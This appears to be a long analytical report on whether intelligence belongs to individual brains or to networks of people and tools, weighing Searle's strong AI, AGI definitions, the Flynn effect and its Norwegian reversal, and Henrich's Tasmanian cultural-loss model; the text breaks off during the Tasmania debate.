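# Is intelligence a property of individual brains or of networks, and what follows for "strong AI"?

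## The claim and the three meanings of "strong AI"

Most psychologists and computer scientists treat intelligence as a property of an individual, such as a person, a dog or a computer program. Some writers think this is a mistake. They hold that intelligence depends on, or even belongs to, a connected system of people, tools, language and institutions, and that a brain on its own has little of it. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because some forecasts of "strong AI" use the single brain as both the model for a machine and the standard for judging it. The critics argue that if intelligence was never a property of single brains, matching one is the wrong goal.

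The critics' general position, which this report calls the network view, comes in stronger and weaker versions. Gershenson (2021) defends a strong one in *Intelligence as information processing*. He writes that "Brains are not essential for intelligence" and counts swarms, bacterial colonies and societies as intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that practically all of them instead assume it belongs to an individual dealing with an environment.

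### Learning, support and ownership

A surveyor measures the height of a hill using trigonometry she learned at school and a theodolite, an instrument that measures angles. One colleague holds the marker at the far end of the line, and another checks the figures. Someone who says her intelligence is really a property of the network could mean any of three things.

The learning claim is that a brain becomes intelligent only by learning from other people and their culture. Without teachers, the surveyor would not have learned trigonometry, and she would be very unlikely to have invented it herself.

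The support claim is that even a trained brain performs well only with suitable tools, people and surroundings at the time of the task. Without her theodolite and colleagues, the surveyor on the hill could make at best a rough guess from what she knows about triangles.

According to the ownership claim, the word "intelligent" belongs to the larger system, of which the brain is only a part. On this view, the team with its instruments finds the height, so the intelligence is the team's.

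Moving from one of these claims to another requires an extra premise, which is easy to overlook. The surveyor's schooling is in the past, so the learning claim leaves open that she could now solve triangles in her head on a desert island. The support claim follows only if we add that what a brain learns from culture stops working without outside support. Her teachers helped produce her ability, but that makes them part of what is intelligent today only if whatever produces an ability also shares in having it. That would be an odd principle, since rain makes a tree grow but is not part of the tree.

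The step from support to ownership needs the premise that whatever a performance requires is part of the performer. A diver needs a tank of air to stay down, yet we say that the diver found the wreck, not the diver and the tank together. Thinking may differ from diving in this respect, but that needs an argument. Barack and Jaegle's argument about the "agent-in-context", an agent together with the parts of its surroundings that its performance on a task requires, bears on this premise.

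The reverse inferences also fail. A surveyor born knowing trigonometry would still need a theodolite, so support does not imply learning. In insect colonies, which Gershenson treats as cases of distributed information processing, intelligence might belong to the colony even though no ant was taught. And the ability to map a county could belong to a surveying firm even if each member did perfectly well alone on smaller jobs.

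### What "strong AI" can mean

The phrase has at least three uses, and an argument that hurts one of them may leave the others alone.

The philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" a precise meaning in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). He contrasted it with "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for testing hypotheses about the mind. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands and whose program explains how people understand. Performance does not settle whether this is true. In his best-known argument, the Chinese room, Searle grants that the machine's answers are faultless but denies that it understands anything.

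The network view undermines strong AI in Searle's sense only if it shows that understanding requires something that running a program cannot supply. The learning claim does not show this if culture merely causes a brain to reach the right internal state, because a copied program might reach the same state without a childhood. The critic needs a stronger claim, such as that a history among other speakers, or a present place among them, is part of understanding itself. The ownership claim may even help strong AI, because some of its defenders replied to Searle that the whole system understands although the person inside it does not. Searle's own reason for rejecting strong AI gives the network view little support, since he attributed the mind's capacity to be about things to the causal powers of the brain, not to networks.

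A second and now more common use equates strong AI with human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do about the range of cognitive tasks a person can. This use leaves open whether the machine understands anything in Searle's sense. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes assessing machines with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Because the comparison is with a well-educated adult, this standard already includes the schooling that the learning claim requires, and a machine that only matched an untaught brain would fail it.

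To argue against human-level AI, proponents of the network view would have to show that a machine cannot have teachers, instruments and colleagues, or anything that does the same work. Showing that people need them is not enough. Even so, the learning and support claims weaken forecasts that estimate the computing power of a brain and expect intelligence to follow once hardware matches it. A forecaster who argues this way still has to explain how the machine would be educated.

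*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, points out that a standardised procedure does not by itself show that a human test still measures the same thing when a machine takes it. The review also faults the test-based definition for leaving open whether prompted performance is enough. This is another form of the support claim, since someone has to write the prompt. A machine that does well only under a skilled prompter is more like the surveyor with her team than the surveyor in an exam hall.

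In its third use, "strong AI" means superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The ownership claim makes it unclear whether to compare the machine with a gifted person or with a whole field, such as all physicists working together, which can do enormously more. The second comparison sets a higher standard but doesn't show that a machine can't meet it. To undermine superintelligence, defenders of the network view would have to show that a machine's performance must stall or improve only slowly because it depends on outside things, such as experiments and institutions, that it can neither replace nor speed up. They would also have to explain why many connected machines could not form a larger system of their own.

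### Definitions of intelligence, and where they put the surroundings

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) complain in *On the Measure of a Model* that it has no stable definition in any field that uses it. Two kinds of definition matter most for the dispute.

One family starts from tests. Alfred Binet's 1905 test gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins or remembering digits, and compared each child's raw score with those of other children of the same age. Modern IQ tests keep this comparison by rescaling raw scores to an average of 100, commonly with a standard deviation of 15 in the United States. As Legg and Hutter stress, an IQ is therefore always a position within a group. If everybody improved together, the average would stay at 100, so the rise in raw scores between generations, known as the Flynn effect,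 is visible only when someone compares results across different norms.

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. One common way to extract such a factor from K tests is to find the weighted combination of standardized scores that captures the most variation among people. Its share of the total variation is λ₁/K, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations among the tests. In people this share is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the standard model of human abilities as a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the base.

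Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a hypothesized single mental capacity that would explain it. The regularity is well established, but rival theories explain it without a single capacity, for instance by supposing that separate abilities help one another to grow.

Krakauer's own results show that the statistic is weak evidence about its cause. He ran the same analysis on 19 AI models and five standard tests of AI performance, a sample he acknowledges is small, and got λ₁ = 4.50, which is 90 per cent of the variation and far more than in people. But the models had learned from overlapping text, and later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so the tests could correlate without any common mechanism of reasoning. Correlations also reflect only differences among test-takers. If they have all had the same schooling, that schooling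 doesn't contribute to *g*, however much their abilities depend on it. This matters for the network view because it means a large *g* is no evidence against the learning claim.

The other family defines intelligence by success. Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives perceptions, with rewards to indicate the goal. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this with Pei Wang's rival definition, which stresses a system's adaptation to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

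*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists seventy-odd definitions, and many of the older ones also mention surroundings. David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, wrote of dealing effectively with the environment. Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities needed to survive and advance "within a particular culture", and Howard Gardner of solving problems or making products that some culture values. Edwin Boring's definition, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, does not mention surroundings, and neither does Arthur Jensen's, a general factor running through all performance.

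Wechsler's and Anastasi's definitions do not support the ownership claim, because they still attribute intelligence to an individual. The surroundings only set the problem or decide what counts as success. Legg and Hutter treat culture as part of the agent's environment, but their definition does not fix where the agent stops. The agent could be the surveyor alone, with the theodolite outside the boundary, or the whole team. Gershenson accepts that an observer chooses the agent's boundaries and goals, so the same formalism can cover an organism or a colony. This makes the ownership claim easy to state, but also weak. If the observer chooses the boundary, "the team is intelligent" does not contradict "the surveyor is intelligent", and the critic of single-brain thinking needs some further reason why the wider boundary is the right one.

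The learning claim also depends on what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter note that ordinary IQ tests measure present knowledge and one-off problem solving, so someone with a great capacity to learn but little education may score badly. If intelligence is that capacity, they say, it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent. On this reading, an untaught brain can already be intelligent, and culture gives it material to work on. The learning claim is much more plausible if "intelligence" means developed ability, such as a surveyor's ability to measure a hill.

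### Turing's isolated man

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave an early version of the network view in *Intelligent Machinery*, which he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948. He wrote that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power". Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, explains that he meant isolation from other people, not from the physical world. Turing thought a person has to spend the first twenty years or so absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a very few discoveries and pass them on. He also imagined a wolf born with a human cortex. He saw little reason to think it would gain any advantage unless it lived among wolves that could already speak and hand down information, though he admitted that this was speculative.

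This is a strong form of the learning claim, but Turing went further about discovery. He thought that intellectual activity consisted mainly of search, and he distinguished searches by what carries them out. Brains conduct "intellectual" searches for combinations with particular properties, and natural selection searches for combinations of genes. He said we must regard the search for new techniques as "carried out by the human community as a whole". That is an ownership claim, but only about one activity, since Turing left much of thinking to the individual brain. Sterrett emphasizes his remark that people remain in frequent communication with one another as adults, which brings Turing close to the support claim as well.

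None of this led Turing to doubt that machines could be intelligent. Gonçalves, in a study of his post-war thought, suggests that he sincerely believed such machines were possible. Turing drew a method from people's dependence on others. If education organises a human cortex that starts out unorganised, it could also organise a machine. His report describes training machines by rewards and punishments, in one case until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed. On Sterrett's reading, he thought a single good teacher might be enough for one machine, since the teacher brings the influence of human society.

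Turing's report is a reason to be wary of any argument that goes directly from "intelligence needs a network" to "strong AI is impossible". The evidence people now cite ranges from IQ scores to groups of AI agents. For each piece, we have to ask what happened, whether it is evidence for the learning, support or ownership claim, and whether that claim bears on Searle's thesis, human-level AI, superintelligence or none of them.

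## The twentieth-century rise in IQ scores

During the twentieth century, each generation did better on intelligence tests than the one before it. Genes do not change that fast across a whole population, so most explanations are environmental. Some proponents of the network view treat the rise as a sign that intelligence was never a property of single brains. To judge that claim, we need to know which abilities rose and why.

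### How the rise came to light

IQ test publishers periodically release a new edition and test it on a fresh sample of the population, whose average score is set at 100. Suppose a group of children takes both editions and averages 100 on the new one but 108 on the old one. Since the same children took both tests, the difference is probably because the sample used to set the old norms was about eight points weaker than the new sample.

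James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, applied this reasoning to American test records. In 1984 he reported that average scores had risen 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year, according to *People Are Getting Dumber*, a Reason magazine article about later research. An average American of 1978 would therefore have scored about 114 against the norms of 1932.

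Three years later Flynn extended the comparison to other countries. Flynn and the economist William Dickens (2001) write in a summary of their paper, *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, that in many countries the current generation outscored the last by 9 to 20 points. They also mention indirect evidence that the gains began in Britain with people born as early as 1872, before IQ tests existed.

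Two large meta-analyses estimate that IQ scores rose about three points a decade over the twentieth century. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of young Danish men, cites both and adds that the pace varied over time. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, some countries gained seven or eight points a decade while the United States gained three.

### Which abilities rose

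These averages hide large differences between kinds of question. Flynn gives figures for American children in *Shattering Intelligence*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Most come from the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), which has ten subtests. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a separate test made up entirely of visual patterns.

| Test | What the child has to do | Gain, 1947–2002, in IQ points |
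|---|---|---|
| Information (WISC) | answer questions of general knowledge | 2 |
| Arithmetic (WISC) | solve arithmetical problems | 4 |
| Full Scale (WISC) | all ten subtests together | almost 18 |
| Similarities (WISC) | say what two things have in common | 24 |
| Raven's Progressive Matrices | find the rule in a pattern of shapes | about 27.5 |

Information and Similarities are both good measures of *g*, so in any given year a child who does well on one will probably do well on the other. Over 55 years, though, the average child improved a great deal at Similarities and hardly at all at Information.

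Flynn explains the gain on Similarities with the question of what dogs and rabbits have in common. A child who answers that you use dogs to hunt rabbits is right, but the test gives credit for answering that both are mammals. Flynn thinks that children gradually learned to look at the world through "scientific spectacles", sorting things into abstract classes instead of thinking first about their use. He suspects that general knowledge did not improve because a more visual culture discouraged reading, but he offers little evidence for this.

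Better schooling doesn't explain the rise in scores very well. After 1950, in countries such as Britain and the United States, gains were small or absent on the tests closest to what schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, but huge on tests of solving unfamiliar problems on the spot. Flynn and Dickens suggest, very tentatively, that the cause was a change in daily life, in which jobs required more initiative, leisure became more mentally demanding, and parents with smaller families took their children's questions more seriously. If this is right, culture changed how people think largely without lessons.

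Skills that go together in individuals can have separate causes. Flynn says that American schools have taught matrix puzzles since 1990 in the hope of improving children's mathematics, because children who are good at one tend to be good at the other. He considers this a waste of time. The gain of 27.5 points on Raven's alongside 4 on Arithmetic suggests that getting better at the puzzles does little for arithmetic.

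### How a small push could produce a large gain

Studies of twins seemed to show that such a rise was impossible. Identical twins raised in different homes grow up to have very similar IQs. The psychologist Arthur Jensen concluded from such evidence that genetic differences account for about 75 per cent of the variance in IQ. In 1973 he used that figure to argue against a purely environmental explanation of the 15-point gap between the average scores of white and black Americans.

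Flynn noticed that the same arithmetic ruled out the gains between generations. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if genes account for 75 per cent of the variance, everything else has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points. A gain of 20 points is about 2.7 times that, so by this rough calculation the average member of the new generation would need better surroundings than 99.6 per cent of the old generation had. Flynn's own calculation put those surroundings in the old generation's top 0.1 per cent. Nobody believed that, yet the gains were real and far too quick to be genetic.

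Dickens and Flynn's solution, proposed in a 2001 paper, is that people's surroundings come to match their abilities. In their basketball example, a boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he plays more and gets better. He is then more likely to make the school team and get coaching, which improves his game further. His small genetic advantage becomes a large advantage in skill, most of which comes from practice and coaching.

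Two equations are enough to show how this works. They are a simplification of the model, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and not the equations that Dickens and Flynn published:

P = G + E

E = bP + cM + u

P is a person's ability, G is the part that comes directly from genes, and E is the part that comes from surroundings. M is the average ability of the population. The number b measures how much a person's own ability improves her surroundings, and c measures how much other people's ability does. Anything else that makes her surroundings better or worse, such as a good tutor, goes into u. Putting the second equation into the first gives

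P = (G + cM + u) / (1 − b).

Let b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, and suppose one girl gets a tutor who raises her ability by 1 point and stays with her. Because she is better at her work, she finds harder books and teachers who take more interest in her, which adds 0.5 points. That improvement adds another 0.25, and so on, for a total gain of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points. One girl doesn't noticeably change the average, so M stays the same.

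If everyone gets such a tutor, each person gains as the girl did, but M also rises, so everybody has abler friends, colleagues and parents. Each point of improvement now adds 0.75 in the next round instead of 0.5, and the average rises by 1/(1 − 0.5 − 0.25) = 4 points. Dickens and Flynn call this extra effect the social multiplier. The sum of b and c must be below 1, or the gains would grow without limit.

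The feedback explains why twin studies can make surroundings look unimportant. A genetic advantage of 1 point also grows to 2 points, and the second point comes through teachers and books. Identical twins share the advantage, so they will attract similar teachers and books even in different homes. A researcher who compares them will attribute both points to genes.

Dickens (2009), in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, adds that most differences between households at a given time are temporary, so they end before the feedback can build on them. Changes that affect a whole generation last, so the feedback multiplies them. If a passing piece of luck in the simplified model raises ability only by its own size, genes can still account for 75 per cent of the variance while u has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. A rise of 20 points then needs a lasting push of only 5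 points, because everyone receives it and the multiplier is 4. That push is two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the new generation's average luck has to match that of someone about three-quarters of the way up the old generation, which is much easier to believe than having to match someone in the top tenth of one per cent.

Critics complained that the social multiplier was too vague to quantify and that the reasoning was circular, because average IQ raises individual IQ, which in turn raises the average. Dickens replied that causes often run in both directions and that simultaneous equations are the standard way to handle them. He answered the charge of vagueness by saying that the multiplier "is a network effect", of a kind that other researchers had already estimated for individual achievement. He also specified that the relevant average is that of the people a person associates with,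 which may differ from the national average.

The reply on circularity is right. The charge of vagueness is harder to dismiss, because we cannot work out the size of the social multiplier from the rise in scores. A gain of 20 points could come from a push of 5 multiplied by 4, or equally from a push of 10 multiplied by 2 with c = 0, meaning that other people's ability has no influence. Dickens and Flynn showed that high heritability is compatible with a large environmental gain, but not that the gain spread from person to person. That would require separate measurements of how people affect one another's test scores.

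Even so, the model adds to the distinction between the learning claim and the support claim. If the girl's tutor leaves, her gain shrinks round by round until it is gone. Similarly, the IQs of children in preschool programmes rise at first, then drift back after the programme ends. Flynn concludes in his essay that "present environment swamps past environment" in its effect on how well a person thinks.

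That resembles the support claim but happens on a different timescale. A child whose programme finished last week can still solve the puzzles today, alone in a quiet room. She loses her advantage over years if she has no use for it. So what a brain learns from culture seems to fade without use, as a language does when nobody around you speaks it. This adds a little to the learning claim, but it is much weaker than the claim that the brain needs its teachers during the test.

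### The fall in Norway and elsewhere

The rise has since stopped or reversed in several countries. The best evidence about why comes from Norway, where military service was compulsory and nearly every young man took an ability test. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 and official records that identified their parents and brothers. Reason reports that the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

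Two proposed explanations for the decline were immigration and less able parents having more children. Both would change the mix of families in the country, but neither would make a younger brother score differently from an older one. Full brothers inherit their genes at random from the same two parents, so there is no reason why the younger brother's genes should be better before 1975 and worse afterwards. Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore compared the trend across families, based on first-born sons, with the trend between brothers in the same family.

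The trends within and across families were almost identical. During the rise, scores went up by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them, and during the fall they went down by 0.33 and 0.34. This match depended on several corrections. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg explains that a simpler analysis that allowed only for birth order and birth year found the same turning point but a much smaller decline within families than across them. The closer match came from families whose first two children were boys, after he and Rogeberg allowed for changes over time in the effect of birth order and for the tendency of a top scorer's brother to be nearer the average. They also adjusted for the growing number of men with no score. These men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages made the fall look smaller than it was.

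The study is strong evidence against genetic explanations and against anything that stays fixed within a family, such as the parents' education. It does not identify the cause, since changes in schooling, the media, health or nutrition could all affect brothers born a few years apart differently. So could a social multiplier, because brothers who share a home still grow up among different classmates. Dickens had already said that his model does not predict whether scores will rise or fall, because the multiplier enlarges whatever change comes first. The fall in Norwegian scores is therefore consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it.

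IQ scores have also fallen outside Norway. A systematic review cited by the Danish study found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Another analysis, covering a longer period, found declines in 13 countries on several continents. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a decline among German 15-year-olds on a test that asks for the missing shapes in a sequence. American scores, however, kept rising by about 0.3 points a year from 1989 to 2014, according to a 2018 review by Flynn and his colleague Michael Shayer that Reason describes. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria also rose between 2005 and 2018.

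Better tools may even have caused some of the decline. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of conscript testing, reports that Norwegian scores for arithmetic and vocabulary fell sharply from the mid-1990s. Its possible explanations include young people's reliance on digital devices for calculation and an outdated vocabulary test. A man who has always had a calculator may do worse than his father on a paper test but better at work. If so, ability with tools could rise while ability without them falls, as we would expect from the support claim. The conscripts' scores are not enough to show whether this happened, because that would require testing both generations with and without the tools.

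### Did ability rise, or only scores?

The outdated vocabulary test shows why a change in scores need not be a change in ability. A word that has gone out of use makes a test harder for young people, however good they are with words. Psychologists look for such problems by testing for measurement invariance. It holds if two people of equal ability can expect the same score whenever they take the test. In the usual model, a person's score x on a question or subtest is

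x = τ + λη + ε,

where η is the ability in question, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, τ is the score to expect when η is zero, and ε is everything else, including luck. If τ and λ are the same for two generations, a difference between their average scores reflects a difference in η. If τ has gone up, the younger generation will score higher with no more ability than its parents had, perhaps because everyone has seen puzzles like these before.

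Researchers fit the model to all the groups at once, force more and more of these numbers to be equal, and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. The Austrian researchers did this for people tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018. The measure of fit changed by at most 0.005 on all six subscales, below the usual limit of 0.01, so they concluded that the changes in scores were changes in ability. The German researchers used the same method. In Norway, a recent study cited in the Nordic review attributes changes in conscripts' scores more to shifts in the properties of the tests. The answer differs between tests and countries, and a rise on one test may be real while a fall on another is partly an artefact.

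Researchers also dispute whether the gains were gains in *g*. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) argue that they were not, partly on the basis of the method of correlated vectors. This method measures the correlation, across subtests, between a subtest's *g* loading (how closely it tracks the general factor) and the size of the effect being studied. The correlation is generally positive when the effect is partly biological, such as the heritability of each subtest or the damage that inbreeding does to scores on it. Armstrong and Woodley interpret the evidence as showing that the Flynn effect does not follow this pattern.

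Flynn accepts that the gains do not follow *g* but denies that this makes them hollow. He points out that the best pianist in a group will probably also be the best organist, but if piano playing improved over a generation and organ playing did not, musicians would still think something important had happened. He argues that anyone who dismisses the gains because they are not on *g* is assuming that only *g* matters. In replies to his essay, Linda Gottfredson defended the unity of *g* and accused him of logical fallacies, while Eric Turkheimer thought Flynn had conceded too much, because he regarded *g* as a convenient way of dividing up abilities and not something psychologists discovered.

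In *What is g?*, Dickens describes a model in which excluding a social group from mentally demanding environments can produce score gaps that correlate closely with *g* loadings, even though the cause is entirely environmental. The model gives no reason, however, to expect real gains over time to correlate with those loadings. If Dickens is right, the method of correlated vectors cannot distinguish biological causes from social ones, and a low correlation does not show that a gain is unreal.

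Flynn and Dickens have the stronger argument where the network view is concerned. Because *g* reflects only differences among test-takers, a new habit of thought that spread to everybody could raise the average a lot without showing up in *g*. But their defence limits what the gains can show. If the gains were in particular skills, such as classifying things and seeing patterns, they show that culture taught those skills, not that it raised a general capacity to learn or reason. Someone who means that capacity by "intelligence" can accept the entire rise with little change to their view.

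### Two theories that place the gain in the network

Two independent writers have built the network view directly into a formula for IQ. The Toronto writer Robert Shour begins with the idea that every society has one general capacity for solving problems, which it applies to everything from language to business. In *A theory of intelligence* (2009), he multiplies three things together to get a person's IQ:

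IQ = innate IQ × C₁ log(solved problems) × C₂ log(population)

C₁ is the share of society's solved problems that the person has learned, and C₂ reflects how well connected they are to other people. Each logarithm has its own base, which Shour estimates separately. He assumes that innate IQ has stayed the same for the last few thousand years, so any rise must come from the other two terms. He then argues that a society's collective IQ and the average person's IQ must grow at the same rate.

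Shour tests this by looking for equal rates of growth in different kinds of collective problem solving, namely IQ scores, the number of words in English and the efficiency of lighting. For IQ he takes the American gain of 3.00 to 3.63 points a decade, divides by the average of 100, and gets a midpoint of 3.315 per cent. Dividing by the average is a mistake, because it is 100 only by psychologists' choice. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same gain would be about 22 points a decade, or 4.4 per cent. Since the growth rate depends on this choice, a match with the growth of a dictionary is not evidence of anything.

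Shour also applies his formula inconsistently. If the number of solved problems grows by a fixed percentage each decade, its logarithm grows by a fixed amount, so IQ should rise linearly. Shour infers that IQ must grow exponentially because the number of solved problems does. When he moves from individuals to averages, he also assumes that the average of a product equals the product of the averages. That would be safe if innate ability were unrelated to learning and connections, but Dickens and Flynn explain the twin studies by supposing that ability and surroundings are correlated.

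Flynn's figures are a more direct problem. If society had one rate for solving all kinds of problems, we would expect Information and Similarities scores to rise together, but Information rose by 2 points and Similarities by 24. The fall in Norwegian scores is also hard to explain, since neither human knowledge nor Norway's population shrank while scores fell. Shour could say that young Norwegians were learning a smaller share of what society knew, so that C₁ fell. But he admits that C₁ and C₂ may be difficult to measure for an individual, and without a measurement they can be adjusted to fit almost any result.

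Alan Griswold finds none of the usual explanations of the Flynn effect convincing and puts even more weight on surroundings. In *The Construction of Intelligence*, he observes that intelligence tests consist of artificial things such as words, digits and patterns. He concludes that intelligence is skill in handling the artificial structure people have added to their environment. Without this structure, he says, there would be no human intelligence to measure.

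Griswold illustrates this with an imaginary history in which the amount of artificial structure was 0 a few hundred thousand years ago, 10 among hunter-gatherers, 20 in early Mesopotamia and 100 today. Each society after the first takes a test suited to its own world, and the average person always gets 60 per cent of the questions right. He multiplies that share by the amount of structure, so the average "absolute" score rises from 0 to 6, then 12, then 60. The brain's ability stays the same throughout. He calls this growth in structure the sole explanation of the Flynn effect and concludes that intelligence "exists less inside our heads than it does in the surrounding environment".

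The table does not support that conclusion, because the entire rise comes from multiplying by amounts Griswold chose himself. It also does not describe how researchers measure the Flynn effect. They compare generations on the same questions, or on test editions they can link, and find that later generations answer more questions correctly, whereas the share of correct answers never changes in Griswold's history.

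Griswold's best argument is a thought experiment. He expects that if time travellers brought home a newborn from a few hundred thousand years ago and raised him today, the child would do about as well as anyone else. If that is true, he would succeed because he grew up with modern buildings, books and computers and learned from them. An adult brought from early Mesopotamia and given a modern test in a modern city would have the same things around him and would still fail. The difference between the two is inside their heads by the time they sit the test, which supports the learning claim and not the ownership claim.

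Griswold also denies that the rise has ended. He argues that artificial structure will keep accumulating as long as civilisation lasts, so intelligence must keep rising, and that tests which don't show this may be out of date. He suggests testing people on multitasking and on programming machines. Such tests might well find new gains. But the Norwegian scores on the old skills fell while the environment became more artificial, so something besides the amount of structure must also affect those scores.

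### What scores earned alone can show

Changes in people's surroundings are enough to explain the data without either theory, because they affected what people learned, practised or ate, and therefore how well they did on the tests. Each person took the test alone, without colleagues or reference books, and the researchers averaged the scores afterwards.

The rise therefore bears mainly on the learning claim. It supports the idea that culture has a large effect on developed ability, but some of it may have nothing to do with learning. Other proposed causes include better nutrition, less disease and heterosis, the benefit that children may get when their parents come from genetically different populations. Researchers who favour heterosis point out that people also became taller. Dickens calls this the best argument his critics have made, but he notes that Americans stopped getting taller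 around 1952 while their IQ scores kept rising. In Norway, height increased among taller people, while IQ increased most among low scorers. The uneven gains across subtests also point towards learning, because it is hard to see why better food would help children so much with Similarities and so little with Information. Nobody has worked out how much of the rise each cause explains.

The rise in scores gives less support to the word "only" in the learning claim. Everyone tested grew up with language, parents and at least some schooling, so we can use their scores to compare upbringings but not to infer how an untaught brain would do. For that we need other evidence, such as what happens when groups lose knowledge that earlier generations built up.

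The social multiplier suggests that the rise in scores belongs, in one sense, to the network, but it does not show that intelligence does. In the simplified model, the fourfold gain appears only when the whole population changes, so studying one girl and her tutor would not reveal it. A collective process can still produce abilities that individuals have. Basketball players who copy and challenge one another raise the standard of play for everyone, and each still takes his own shots. To show that intelligence belongs to the network, a defender would need evidence that the larger system does the task and that its success depends on how the parts work together during it. Scores from people tested alone cannot provide that evidence, however much the average rises.

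The rise in scores does not undermine Searle's thesis about strong AI, which concerns understanding rather than scores, but it does affect how we should state the goal of human-level AI. A machine that matched the average American child of 1947 on the WISC would score about 82 against the 2002 norms, although children's brains had presumably changed very little between those years. "As intelligent as a person" is therefore an incomplete standard unless we specify which people and what upbringing they had. A machine that could learn from people might meet the later standard as well as the earlier one, and the test records give no reason to think it would have to stop there.

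## Human groups: lost technologies and group intelligence tests

Two lines of research study groups rather than individuals. Anthropologists ask what happens to cumulative culture when a population shrinks. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations, beyond what one person could invent. Psychologists give a small group a series of tasks and score the group as a single test-taker.

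### How a population could lose a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and its people then lived in isolation for about ten thousand years. When Europeans arrived, the whole Tasmanian toolkit consisted of about 24 items, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

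The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that isolation itself could have caused the difference. He assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else. On his account, the number of people they could learn from had changed.

Suppose all the young net-makers in a population try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than she is, because watching her work reveals only part of what she knows. A few surpass her through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. Nets improve over time if these rare successes outweigh the usual losses, and a large population has more chances of a rare success.

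Henrich expressed this with two numbers. The first, α, is how far a typical copy falls short of the original. The second, β, is how much the copies differ from one another. Each learner's skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, whose peak lies α below the skill of the person copied. With N learners, two properties of this curve give the result:

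1. The best of the N learners is, on average, β ln N above the group's average.
2. When the next generation copies that person, its average falls α − 0.577β below her.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the first quantity minus the second:

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Skill therefore improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that number, each generation is a little less skilled than the one before.

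A shrinking population can lose skills that are hard to copy while keeping easier ones. As an illustration, suppose β = 1, with α = 8 for a hard skill and α = 5 for an easier one. With 4,000 learners, the hard skill improves by 0.87 units a generation, but with 1,000 it declines by 0.52. The easier skill improves in both cases, by 3.87 and 2.48 units. The hard skill needs about 1,670 learners to survive, and the easier one needs about 83. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 effective learners of a given skill when Europeans arrived, out of a population of about 4,000.

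As people turn to simpler techniques, α falls, and the decline stops at a level that a population of their size can maintain. Henrich thought the archaeological record fitted this pattern. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from seven thousand years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from four thousand years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer.

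### Did it happen in Tasmania?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made seaworthy bark canoes. If there had been too few learners to keep making bone points, Tasmanians should have lost the canoes first.

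The two sides disagree about the canoes, which Henrich describes as crude rafts that women had to pull along while swimming. A more general weakness in his argument is that most of the tools on his list are ones that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed". If mainlanders invented a tool after the sea rose, Tasmanians would lack it without having lost it.

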